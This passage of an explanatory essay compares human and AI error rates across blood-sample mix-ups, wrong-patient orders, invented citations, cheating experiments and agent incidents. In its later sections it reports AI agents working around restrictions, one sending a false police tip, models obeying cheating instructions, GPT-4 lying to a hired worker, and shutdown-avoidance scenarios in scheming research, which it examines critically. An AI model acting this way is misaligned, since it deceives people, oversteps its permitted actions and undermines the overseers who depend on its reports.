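so the laboratory can see only 60% of the swaps. Changing the first two shares to 47% and 42% still gives 0.40. Researchers can therefore divide the number of mismatches by 0.60 to estimate how many samples really came from the wrong person.

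They also have to allow for patients with no earlier result. If h is the share of samples from patients whose group is on file, then

true rate = observed rate / (0.60 × h)

Suppose a laboratory finds five mismatches in 100,000 samples, and half of the samples come from patients with a blood group on file (h = 0.50). The observed rate is one in 20,000. But a mix-up shows as a mismatch only if the patient has a group on file and the two people's groups differ, which has a probability of 0.60. The estimated true rate is therefore 5 / (0.50 × 0.60) = 16.7 per 100,000, or one in 6,000. Most corrections for unrecorded errors rely on a guess about how often people report them. Here the laboratory can look up h and calculate the 0.60 from how common each blood group is.

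*An international study of the performance of sample collection from patients* (Dzik, Murphy and colleagues, 2003) made both corrections. Sixty-two hospitals supplied usable data on more than 690,000 samples. At the median hospital outside Sweden and Finland, one sample in 1,986 (about 0.5 per 1,000) contained the wrong person's blood. The middle half of hospitals ranged from below 0.3 to 0.9 per 1,000. In Sweden and Finland, which have national systems for identifying patients, the rates were too low to estimate. People working under different rules can evidently have very different error rates on the same simple task, so a human baseline from one country may be too strict or too lenient for judging an AI system in another.

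The correction assumes that the blood came from a random stranger, but quite often it didn't. Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy (2026), in *Near Miss*, a chapter in the annual report of the UK's Serious Hazards of Transfusion scheme, list 48 mix-ups between a mother's blood and blood from her baby's umbilical cord. Relatives are more likely than strangers to share a blood group. Based on the shares above and the ordinary rules of inheritance, a mother and child have the same ABO group about 63% of the time, so researchers should divide by 0.37 instead of 0.60 for these mix-ups. Laboratories also test whether blood is D-positive or D-negative, which reveals some of the remaining swaps, but no blood group can distinguish identical twins.

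British hospitals reported 992 cases of wrong blood in tube in 2025, the most in any year so far. The number rose from 734 in 2021 to 986 in 2023, then fell to 899 in 2024. It's hard to tell whether the increase reflects more errors, more samples or more conscientious reporting, because the scheme relies on hospitals to send in reports and the chapter doesn't give the number of samples taken. In the previous year's edition, also called *Near Miss*, Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and colleagues (2025) warn that some areas under-report.

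For 719 of the 2025 cases, the scheme had both the patient's blood group and the group of the blood that the laboratory would have issued. The ABO groups were the same in 140 of these cases, so comparing them can't have exposed the error, and staff must have noticed something else. In one case, a blood count didn't fit the patient's earlier results, and a request form turned out to have the wrong bed number. Only the 579 cases with different groups should be divided by 0.60, which implies about 965 swaps among patients whose group was on file. Dividing all 719 would give 1,198, which is too many.

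Laboratories often ask for a second sample to confirm a new patient's blood group, but the same mistake can affect both samples. Rosa and colleagues describe a doctor who took both samples from the wrong patient with a single needle puncture, labelled one and asked a nurse to label the other. The two samples would have matched. The laboratory caught the error only because it had an older result showing that the intended patient was O D-negative, while the samples were AB D-positive. Analysts try to allow for this kind of dependence when they multiply the error probabilities of several steps.

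Errors can also go unnoticed for years. In 58 of the 2025 reports, the earlier sample was the wrong one, and one of the errors dated from 2009. The wrong result would have looked valid until someone took another sample.

These figures all concern samples for transfusion, where staff know that a mistake could kill someone. Raymond, Dell'Osso and colleagues, in *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?*, applied the same idea to routine blood counts at an American hospital. They determined the blood group of samples labelled with the same patient's name and looked for disagreements. They found 3.17 per 1,000, while staff had identified only 1.15 mislabelled samples per 1,000 over the same period. Staff had caught between 27% and 36% of the mislabelled samples that either method found, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

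The hidden rate is about six times Dzik and colleagues' median. But it comes from a pilot study at one institution, and people may well take less care with a routine blood count than with a sample for transfusion. The researchers say only that the disagreements "most likely" come from mislabelling. Still, the study shows how a hospital can measure an error that almost nobody reports, using blood already taken for another purpose.

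### Finding orders for the wrong patient

Doctors make a similar mistake at the computer. A doctor with several patients' charts open might order an X-ray for the wrong patient, notice, cancel the order and enter it again for the right one. Nobody is harmed and hardly anyone would report it, but the hospital's software logs every step.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched order logs using a "retract-and-reorder" measure, which flags an order if a clinician cancels it within ten minutes and then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. According to the National Quality Forum (NQF), that was 58 per 100,000 orders. One clinician in six did it at least once that year, and one hospital patient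 in 37 received an order meant for someone else.

A cancelled order isn't always a mistake, so the researchers asked the clinicians what had happened. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76.2%) were real errors. Later studies found rates of up to 81.2%. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, explain how to do this well. Software searches for new events every 30 minutes, and interviewers telephone the clinician soon afterwards, before memories fade. They avoid leading questions and stress that it is safe to talk about errors. Some doctors may still say they changed their minds when they had made an error, in which case the true share of errors is a little higher.

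The interviews show how many of the flagged orders were errors, but not how many errors the measure missed. The software doesn't flag an error if the doctor notices it after 11 minutes, a pharmacist notices it first, or nobody notices it. One of the measure's reviewers for NQF objected that, by definition, it counts only errors that somebody caught. A longer time limit would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. Spector and colleagues report that just over half of the cancellations they found within 12 hours came in the first 30 minutes, and that later cancellations are much less likely to be errors.

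Even with these gaps, the measure finds far more errors than voluntary reporting does. In *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*, published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Adelman recalls that staff at NewYork-Presbyterian used to report about six wrong-patient orders a year. Using the measure, the hospital found 10,000 in one year. That means staff had reported roughly one in 1,700, a much smaller share than the 1% of adverse events that staff reported in Classen and colleagues' study. The smaller share seems natural, since a doctor who has already corrected a slip has little to report.

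Researchers can test ways of preventing these errors because so many are on record. Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and more than 900,000 ordering sessions. An alert that asked clinicians to confirm the patient's identity cut the odds of a flagged order by 16%. Making them re-enter the patient's identity before ordering cut the odds by 40%. If the researchers had relied on six reports a year, they might not have known even after decades whether either method worked.

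Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, studied how often wrong-patient imaging orders reach a patient. In 2019, clinicians in one large health system placed 293,039 orders for imaging that involved radiation. The retract-and-reorder measure, which detects orders that a clinician cancels and soon places for a different patient, flagged 148 of them. In three other cases, the wrong patient received the radiation. Clinicians therefore appear to catch 98% of their own wrong-patient orders in time.

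The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only three completed errors, which give a 95% range of 0.4% to 5.7% for the share that reached a patient. The two kinds of error also had different chances of being counted, because software found the near misses while the three completed errors came from hospitals' reports to New York State. If the hospitals had reported only a quarter of the patients who received the wrong scan, the true number would be 12 and the share would be 7.5%.

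### How should an AI system be compared with these clinicians?

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system place imaging orders, which staff then check. The system picks the wrong patient in 10 of every 100,000 orders, and the staff catch 80% of those. The system itself never cancels an order. These numbers are invented, but the clinicians' figures in the table come from Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues:

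| Measure, per 100,000 orders | Clinicians | AI system with staff checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-patient orders placed | 51.5 | 10 |
| Orders that retract-and-reorder would flag | 50.5 | 0 |
| Orders that reached the wrong patient | 1 | 2 |

The AI system makes about a fifth as many wrong-patient orders as the doctors, but twice as many of its errors reach a patient. A hospital that used retract-and-reorder for both would give the AI system a perfect score, because the measure counts an error only when whoever made it corrects it. Another hospital might check every order the AI system placed but use incident reports for its doctors. It would find 10 errors per 100,000 orders for the AI system and about 1 for the doctors, and would conclude that the doctors were ten times better at choosing the right patient, even though they choose the wrong one about five times as often.

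Wrong orders that reach patients do the most harm, so a hospital should usually compare those when deciding whether to adopt the system. The number of errors before checking is still worth knowing because the share that staff catch can change. If staff come to trust the AI system and catch half of its errors instead of 80%, the number reaching patients will rise from two to five per 100,000 without any change in the software.

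Blood groups allow a fairer comparison, because the laboratory would check each result against the patient's file in the same way whether a machine or a nurse labelled the tube. Nobody has to decide whether the machine made a mistake, and it doesn't matter whether anyone knows who did the labelling. If the machine and the nurses see similar patients, the chance of detecting a mislabelled tube is the same for both, so it cancels out when their error rates are compared. If the hospital used the machine only for patients on their first visit, the laboratory would find no mismatches, because it would have no earlier blood group to compare.

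Clinical notes are harder to audit because there is often nothing to compare them with. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues documented transcripts in which speech-recognition software had invented text. If an AI note-taker adds a cough that the patient never mentioned, or a doctor writes the previous patient's cough in the wrong note, a reviewer who reads the chart will see an ordinary symptom. According to *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, researchers widely accept the review of medical records as the gold standard for finding adverse events, but this method can't reveal that the record itself is false.

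A clinical note could be checked against a recording of the consultation, just as a blood sample is checked against the blood group on file. Researchers could record a few thousand consultations, ask the clinicians to write their notes as usual, and have the AI system write notes on the same consultations. Reviewers would then check both sets against the recordings, in random order and without being told who wrote which, though they might guess from the style.

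An audit comparing how often clinicians and an AI system invent findings would need a fairly large sample. If clinicians invented a finding in 1% of notes and the AI system did so in 2%, the audit would need about 2,300 notes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If reviewers found no inventions in 500 notes by clinicians, the clinicians' true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

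Reviewers also disagree with each other, and percent agreement, the usual way of reporting this, can hide how much. The Estonian study cites a review in which people using the trigger tool agreed on 83% to 94% of their decisions. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 notes and each flag 50 as containing an invented finding. If they flag completely different notes, they still agree on the other 900, which is 90% agreement. The error rate is then 10% if one reviewer's flag is enough to count an error, and zero if both must flag the same note.

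Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and slightly below 0 for these two reviewers. The review that the Estonian study cites found an average kappa of 0.65 for the trigger tool, which is decent but leaves many disputed cases. For a rare error, it would be better to publish how many cases each reviewer flagged, how many both flagged, and what happened to the rest. Readers could then see whether there were enough disputed cases to reverse the comparison between AI and humans.

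Severity is also hard to compare, because reviewers can grade an error by the harm it did or the harm it could have done. The errors in the 992 British blood samples did no harm, since staff discovered them before anyone received the wrong blood. But in 336 of the 719 cases with known blood groups, or 47%, the patient could have received incompatible red cells, which can be fatal. If reviewers graded a machine's labelling errors by potential harm and the nurses' by actual harm, they would call nearly half of the machine's errors dangerous and none of the nurses', even if both had mislabelled the same tubes.

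## How often do people invent sources or cheat at work, compared with AI systems?

AI systems can cite articles that nobody wrote. To count how often people did the same without ChatGPT's help, researchers can check the references in papers published before its release in November 2022. They can do this at any time because the papers survive and they can look up whether each cited work exists, whereas reviewers can check a clinical note only if somebody recorded the consultation.

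### Looking for invented references in old papers

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked every paper from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. Their software flagged any reference without a perfect match in public databases, and they checked the flagged references, five to ten per paper, by hand. They ignored misspellings and a few missing words. If they still couldn't find a work, they looked for it in the journal or proceedings cited. They found no "mysterious" references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 were loose rewordings of a real title, so not all were invented.

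If the 2021 proceedings also had about 350 papers, the rule of three puts the upper limit for that year at 0.9% of papers, compared with 3.7% in 2025.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched 113,588 references from papers on computing education published between 2021 and April 2026. They counted a reference as invented only if it contained provably false details and repeated searches turned up no valid record. Most of the suspicious references had more ordinary explanations. For example, of 828 references whose authors didn't match the publisher's catalogue, 229 were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the database. All 30 references they confirmed as invented came from papers published in 2025 and 2026. Thirteen matched no real work, and the other 17 combined a real title with false authors.

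The search could not have caught every invented reference. Software matched 39,620 references to the catalogue, and Denny and colleagues followed up those with the wrong authors. Of the other 73,968, they followed up only 904 that seemed to cite the field's own conferences and journals. They could therefore detect invented references among only about 40,500. If two thirds of these date from 2021 to 2024, the upper limit on the rate of invented references for those years is one in 9,000, compared with a measured rate of about one in 450 since then. Using only 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, would roughly double the limit.

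A larger study did find untraceable references from before ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (2026) used software to extract 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The software flagged 2,530 references for which it found no title that was at least 90% similar, and research assistants checked each one at least twice. More than half were real works, and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Of these, 136 had errors such as a wrong title, and 603 were "ghosts" that nobody could trace. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61% did in 2025.

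The totals imply that at least 36 of the 20,305 papers from 2020 to 2022, or about one in 560, contained a ghost. At least 0.76% of papers each year had an invalid reference, which makes at least 154 over those three years. Only 118 papers in all six years had errors but no ghosts, so even if all 118 came from the first three, at least 36 papers with ghosts remain. That rate is compatible with the clean 2021 sample of Bienz and colleagues, because 350 papers would then contain no ghosts slightly more than half the time.

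A ghost citation isn't necessarily invented, though. One 2022 paper cites a work that doesn't appear in the 2021 conference proceedings it names. The paper's authors may have made the work up, or they may have seen a draft that was never published. *GhostCite* suggests that some ghosts are internal papers that outsiders can't get. People also copy each other's mistakes. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for a well-known method called AugMix, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it, so it's better to count them as one error.

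People made similar errors in references long before computers. For half a century, medical bibliographies listed a "Dr. O. Úplavici", who is mentioned in the title of Agaimy (2025), *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT*. "O úplavici" is Czech for "On dysentery", the title of a real article by somebody else. Someone who found the same error in a new paper might well attribute it to a language model.

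### Two audits of one archive

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They compared each title with two large databases and then with Google Scholar, allowing for small spelling differences. Even before ChatGPT, a small share matched nothing, mostly because software had misread the title or the journal was obscure. They took this share as the baseline and attributed any later increase to language models. By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive for the social sciences.

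This subtraction corrects for typing mistakes, since people presumably mistype titles about as often as they used to, but it can't provide a human rate of invention. If people made up one reference in 10,000 in 2021 and still do, Zhao and colleagues would subtract those inventions along with the noise. The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a hand check of 100 unmatched references from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025.

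Running the same check on older references would estimate the human rate with little work. Suppose 0.2% of references from 2021 match nothing, and reviewers look into 300 of these and find no inventions. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1% for the invented share of unmatched references, which is 0.002% of all references, or one in 50,000. Without the software, reviewers would have to check 150,000 references to establish the same limit. The calculation assumes that the software never matches an invented title to a real one.

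Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, used a different method on the same biomedical archive. They compared each of 97.1 million references with the record under its PubMed number and used a language model to set aside shortened or reworded titles. They counted a reference as fabricated only if they couldn't find it in any of four databases. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

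The audit covers no years before ChatGPT, but the 2023 rate may be close to a pre-ChatGPT baseline. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the researchers expected AI-assisted papers to reach the archive only from mid-2024, because publishing takes time. In a blind check, 9% of the flagged references turned out not to be fabrications, which suggests about 360 false alarms in the whole audit. If these were spread evenly over the three years, they would make up more than a third of the 2023 cases, and the true rate would be lower. It could also be higher, because the audit could not count invented references without a PubMed number.

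| Papers checked | What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | Papers with a mysterious reference | 0% (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
| Computing education | Provably false references | 0 (2021–2024) | 30 (2025 to April 2026) |
| AI and computer security | Papers with an invalid reference | 0.76–0.98% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Biomedicine, Topaz's method | Papers with a fabricated reference | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
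| Biomedicine, Zhao's method | Unmatched references above the 2022 level | 0% by definition | 0.27% (August 2025) |

All five comparisons show an increase, but its size varies widely. Topaz and colleagues found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao's biomedical sample, which covers the same archive a few months earlier, shows an increase equal to 0.27% of references. At about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times Topaz's figure. A human rate and an AI-era rate should therefore come from the same audit.

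### What do models do when nobody checks?

The later rates describe people who use AI, because authors and reviewers could remove invented references before publication. *GhostCite* also asked 13 models directly for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst, with GPT-5 at 51%. By contrast, Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a reference outright and never succeeded, though it often got authors and other details wrong. The *GhostCite* team used an outside service that may not have activated all of the models' search tools.

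Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the software around a model can greatly affect how often it invents references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent any. They retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The tools still make some errors, such as citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

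A closer human comparison for the 14% or the 95% would be a researcher who has to write down 20 references from memory. Many researchers would probably get titles and years wrong, and some might guess. Comparing either figure with the rate in old papers would be unfair, because the people who wrote them could look things up and had weeks to do it. Unless the rules allowed both people and models to leave blanks, the memory test would also measure how willing each is to do so.

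### Why 2,184 court cases are not a rate

In 2023 a New York judge punished two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. The legal technology company Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves.

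To turn the count into a rate, researchers would need to know how many documents could have contained an invented case. If American courts had received over the period 10 million filings that cite cases, 1,492 would be one in 6,700. With 100 million, it would be one in 67,000. To calculate the error rate of AI systems, researchers would need to know how many of those filings people wrote with AI, which courts usually can't tell.

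The numerator is also incomplete, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes, with a few exceptions, only cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. An invented case is therefore counted only if it ends up in a filing, somebody looks it up, and the judge writes about it. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, so part of the growth since 2023 may come from more careful checking.

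The database can't supply a human rate for comparison because it covers only cases where AI use is established or alleged. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a possible human error that was attributed to AI. In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court didn't determine where they came from. A different tracker, run by the company Axis Intelligence, still listed generative AI as the system involved. The lawyer may be wrong, but if everyone assumes that invented cases come from AI, none will be counted as human errors.

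Old court briefs could settle this in the same way as old scientific papers. Researchers could draw 5,000 briefs at random from the years before 2022 and look up every case they cite. With 20 citations per brief, that is 100,000 citations, and if none were invented, the upper limit on the share of invented citations would be one in 33,000. Counting briefs would be safer, since a careless lawyer might invent several citations at once, and would give a limit of one brief in 1,700. If a citation had the wrong page number but the parties' names led to a real case, reviewers would have to treat it as a typing mistake, and they would have to apply the same rule to recent briefs.

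### How often do people cheat when they can?

Dishonesty leaves fewer traces, because people who cheat usually try to hide it. Psychologists get round this by offering people a chance to cheat that looks safe. In one common experiment, participants flip a coin in private and win money if they report heads. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but an honest group should report heads about half the time. If a share r reports heads, the share of people with tails who lied is

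(r − 0.5) / 0.5

so if 65% report heads, 30% of the people who flipped tails lied. The denominator is the people who flipped tails, since the others had no reason to lie.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments of this and similar kinds, with about 44,000 choices. Roughly half of the participants lied about private die rolls, and a similar share lied when they marked their own puzzles. People cheated more in laboratory studies than in studies elsewhere. The researchers also found strong signs of publication bias, so the averages may be off. Even so, small-scale cheating is common when people expect to get away with it.

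Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied whether people are less honest when a machine reports die rolls for them (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, such as maximising profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. Cheating may have been easier because they didn't have to tell the machine to lie.

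They also asked participants to write instructions for an agent that would report on the participants' behalf, then gave the same instructions to human agents and language models. When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time and models about 60% to 95%, depending on the task and the model. Warnings added to the models' prompts reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

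On these figures, the models were between 1.5 and 3.8 times as likely as people to comply. This is much better evidence than a collection of incidents, because people and models had the same instructions and the researchers counted refusals as well as compliance. But the models came out in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also measures obedience to a dishonest request, not cheating on one's own initiative. A model that never cheats unless told to could do badly on this test, and a person who refuses to cheat for a stranger might still lie about a coin flip for money.

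The human rates also depend heavily on the set-up. About half of the people in Gerlach's die-roll experiments lied, compared with 5% of those who reported their own rolls in Köbis's study. Differences in the rewards, or in how likely participants thought it was that someone could check, may explain part of the gap. An AI system that lied in 20% of trials would look honest compared with Gerlach's participants but very dishonest compared with Köbis's.

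### Agent incidents have no denominator

AI agents, which can use websites and other software on their own, sometimes do things that nobody asked for. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude models had taken such actions on real websites. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July 2026, one model sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders.

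False tips that people send to the police don't provide a human rate for this error, because a hoaxer who wants attention is doing something different from an AI agent in the middle of an assigned task. A closer comparison might be an office worker who types made-up details into a live web form to see whether it works. Nobody records how often workers do this, or how often they have the chance.

A fair human rate would have to come from people doing the same task. If the agent had to complete a form without the necessary information, human participants should get the same form and lack the same information. They should also be under the same pressure, because an agent told to finish whatever happens has less reason to stop than a contractor who gets paid either way. Their access should match too, because someone without a password can't misuse it, and someone who can phone a manager may not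 need to improvise. Researchers would have to use a copy of the website so that no false tip reached the police.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in a million tasks. A company that runs it a million times has a 63% chance of at least one incident. An employee with the same error rate who does 1,000 tasks a year has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year. The agent is much more likely to make the news, although the two are equally reliable. A thousand such employees would together run the same risk as the agent.

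No affordable experiment could measure how often people commit acts this rare, although testers can estimate the rate of very rare outputs from a model. Experiments can measure more common misbehaviour in people. Suppose an agent works around a restriction in 3% of test runs, and none of 200 contractors does so in the same test. The upper limit on the human rate is then 1.5%, which would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the agent's 3% came from enough runs.

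### Do anecdotes show that AI systems scheme?

Some researchers suspect that incidents like these are early signs of "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals an AI system's developers didn't intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that much of the evidence is too weak to show this. They compare it with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

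Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get past a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser. Other researchers counted how often models cheated at chess, but their definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might have just been bad ones.

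Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many experiments have no proper control condition. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. This shows that models follow instructions, which was already known. In others, a model has two conflicting goals and sometimes chooses the one that sounds sinister, such as avoiding shutdown. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutdown is weak evidence that it wants to survive.

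The baseline they ask for mostly measures how often a model would do something for an innocent reason, such as confusion or chance. A human baseline would show whether people in the same position would do it too. Both would be useful. If 30% of office workers also chose the sinister option in a role-play, the scenario would probably be pushing everyone towards it. Even if none did, the model could still be acting out a story rather than scheming.

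A common reply is that one serious act may justify concern, however rare it is and whatever people do. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but they think researchers also need to know whether the behaviour repeats. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and observers would need to see more calls to know which. They also argue that high stakes don't justify a lower standard of evidence, because lowering it encourages groupthink and could damage the credibility of safety research.

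Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. One serious act in 1,000 test runs shows that the system can do it, at least in those conditions. But the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180, which is far too wide for a comparison with people. If the act could kill someone, even the lowest rate in that range may be unacceptable, and developers can restrict the system's access before they know its motive. They still need controlled tests to find out why the act happened and whether the restriction works.

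## What goes wrong when AI and humans are assumed to be equally reliable?

When nobody has measured how often humans make a particular mistake, people often guess. Some assume the rate is zero because they have never heard of anyone making the mistake. Others reason that nobody is perfect and assume that humans make it as often as the AI system does. This second guess is the parity assumption. Other beliefs can also depend on it, such as the belief that a system with fewer accidents can't be worse at anything in particular, or that a colleague who checks people's work can check a machine's just as well.

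### "Nobody has ever done that"

If there is no record of a person making a certain mistake, we can only put an upper limit on how often people make it. Concluding that they never make it would require assuming that the mistake would be on record if they did, but many records would not contain it even if people made it.

Researchers sometimes assume, without noticing, that humans make no errors. They often score AI-written medical notes against clinicians' notes on the same consultations, so whatever the clinician wrote counts as correct. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 of these reference notes against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

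More than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts, which doctors may leave out to keep a note short. Others were plain errors or guesses recorded as facts. One doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. An AI system graded against that note would lose marks for correctly writing "possible contusion".

The same team also examined 565 notes from three commercial AI note-takers. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A doctor filling in a standard template in a hurry might make the same mistake, even though it sounds like one no doctor would make. Finding out would require searching doctors' telephone notes. The team verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the AI notes. All of the clinicians' notes had discrepancies, but the two audits used different rules, so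 these results don't show that AI notes are better.

Assuming that people never fail can keep a safer system out of use. Suppose a clinic writes 20,000 notes a year, and an AI system would invent a finding in 1 of every 200. The clinic's doctors invent one in 1 of every 50, but nobody has checked. A manager who assumes that the doctors never invent findings will reject the AI system because it would invent 100 a year, and the doctors will continue to invent 400.

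*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than human advisers. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Other studies have found the opposite bias, a preference for algorithms over human judgement.

### "People make mistakes too"

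People and the AI system may well both make the mistake, but that doesn't mean they make it about equally often, because two rates above zero can differ by any factor.

Suppose a company produces 100,000 reports a year and wants to use an AI system that invents a figure in one report in 1,000. If its staff invent a figure in one report in 100,000, switching to the AI will raise the number of invented figures from one a year to 100. If its staff invent a figure in one report in 100, switching will cut the number from 1,000 a year to 100. Pointing out that people make mistakes too doesn't help the company decide whether to switch, because it is true in both cases.

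Koopman expects defenders of Waymo's record with school buses to say "people do it too." One reply is that companies promised robotaxis that would not drive like terrible human drivers. That is a fair answer to the excuse, but it doesn't show how Waymo's error rate compares with that of human drivers. In Austin, the ratio between the two rates ranged from 1.3 to 65, depending on the denominator.

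Assuming that AI and humans are equally reliable may seem natural because we are used to predicting other people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Vafa and colleagues, who asked participants to predict performance on one task from performance on another. Participants predicted well for people but badly for language models. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a model to struggle with whatever people find hard. A manager who sees an AI system make a few familiar mistakes may therefore assume that its other mistakes will be familiar too.

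Even if two error rates are equal, the errors can differ. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs by human developers with programs by ChatGPT and two other models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more unused parts, more leftover debugging code and more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. A company that relied on equal defect counts in 2025 could therefore have ended up with fewer maintenance problems but more serious security vulnerabilities. Newer models may have a different mix of defects.

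### "It's safer overall"

Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries per unit of exposure, which might be 100 million miles, and at most one of them is of a kind that people hardly ever cause. An AI system covers the same distance:

| Injuries per unit of exposure | Human drivers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 99 or 100 | 20 |
| New kind | At most 1 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |

The AI system is four times safer overall but at least five times worse on the new kind of injury. We can't tell from the total whether the improvement extends to every kind of injury, so anyone who uses it to conclude that the system is no worse at any particular error is making an assumption.

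It is harder to say whether the five new injuries should count against the system. The argument for judging by total harm is that 75 fewer people get hurt, and a broken leg is just as painful when the cause is familiar. Engineers call this standard a positive risk balance, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes it as a common approach, usually based on death rates. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of these vehicles is that anything that slows automation harms the people who die in the meantime. Waymo made this kind of argument when it cited its low pedestrian injury rate in the school-bus dispute.

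The new injuries might be more serious than the others, but they would have to be much more serious for the AI system to do more harm than people. If each counts as w ordinary injuries and people cause none of them, the harm is equal when 20 + 5w = 100, so w is 16. If people cause one of the new injuries, w is nearly 20.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen think each kind of risk also needs its own limit. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, they want companies to achieve a positive risk balance without driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Koopman would require a robotaxi to behave at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. He sees no reason to let a company excuse passing a school bus by pointing to years without an accident, since a motorist can't get out of a ticket that way.

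*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin also objects to relying on totals because risk can shift onto vulnerable people. Suppose three of the 100 people injured by human drivers are cyclists, while the AI system injures one cyclist in a familiar way and all five victims of the new failure are cyclists. Injuries to cyclists then double from three to six, while injuries to everyone else fall by about four fifths. Cyclists could reasonably object that others are getting safer at their expense. Waymo has recorded too few crashes with cyclists to show whether anything like this has happened.

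A crash total also leaves out harm that involves no crash. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo that held up an ambulance during the response to a mass shooting until a police officer climbed into the car and moved it. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called emergency services nearly 99 times about passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out of the car. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hail company Lyft, argue that a human driver is a safeguard as well as a risk, because a driver would notice a passenger in trouble. They are probably right, but they give no figures for how often taxi drivers block ambulances or fail to notice that a passenger is ill.

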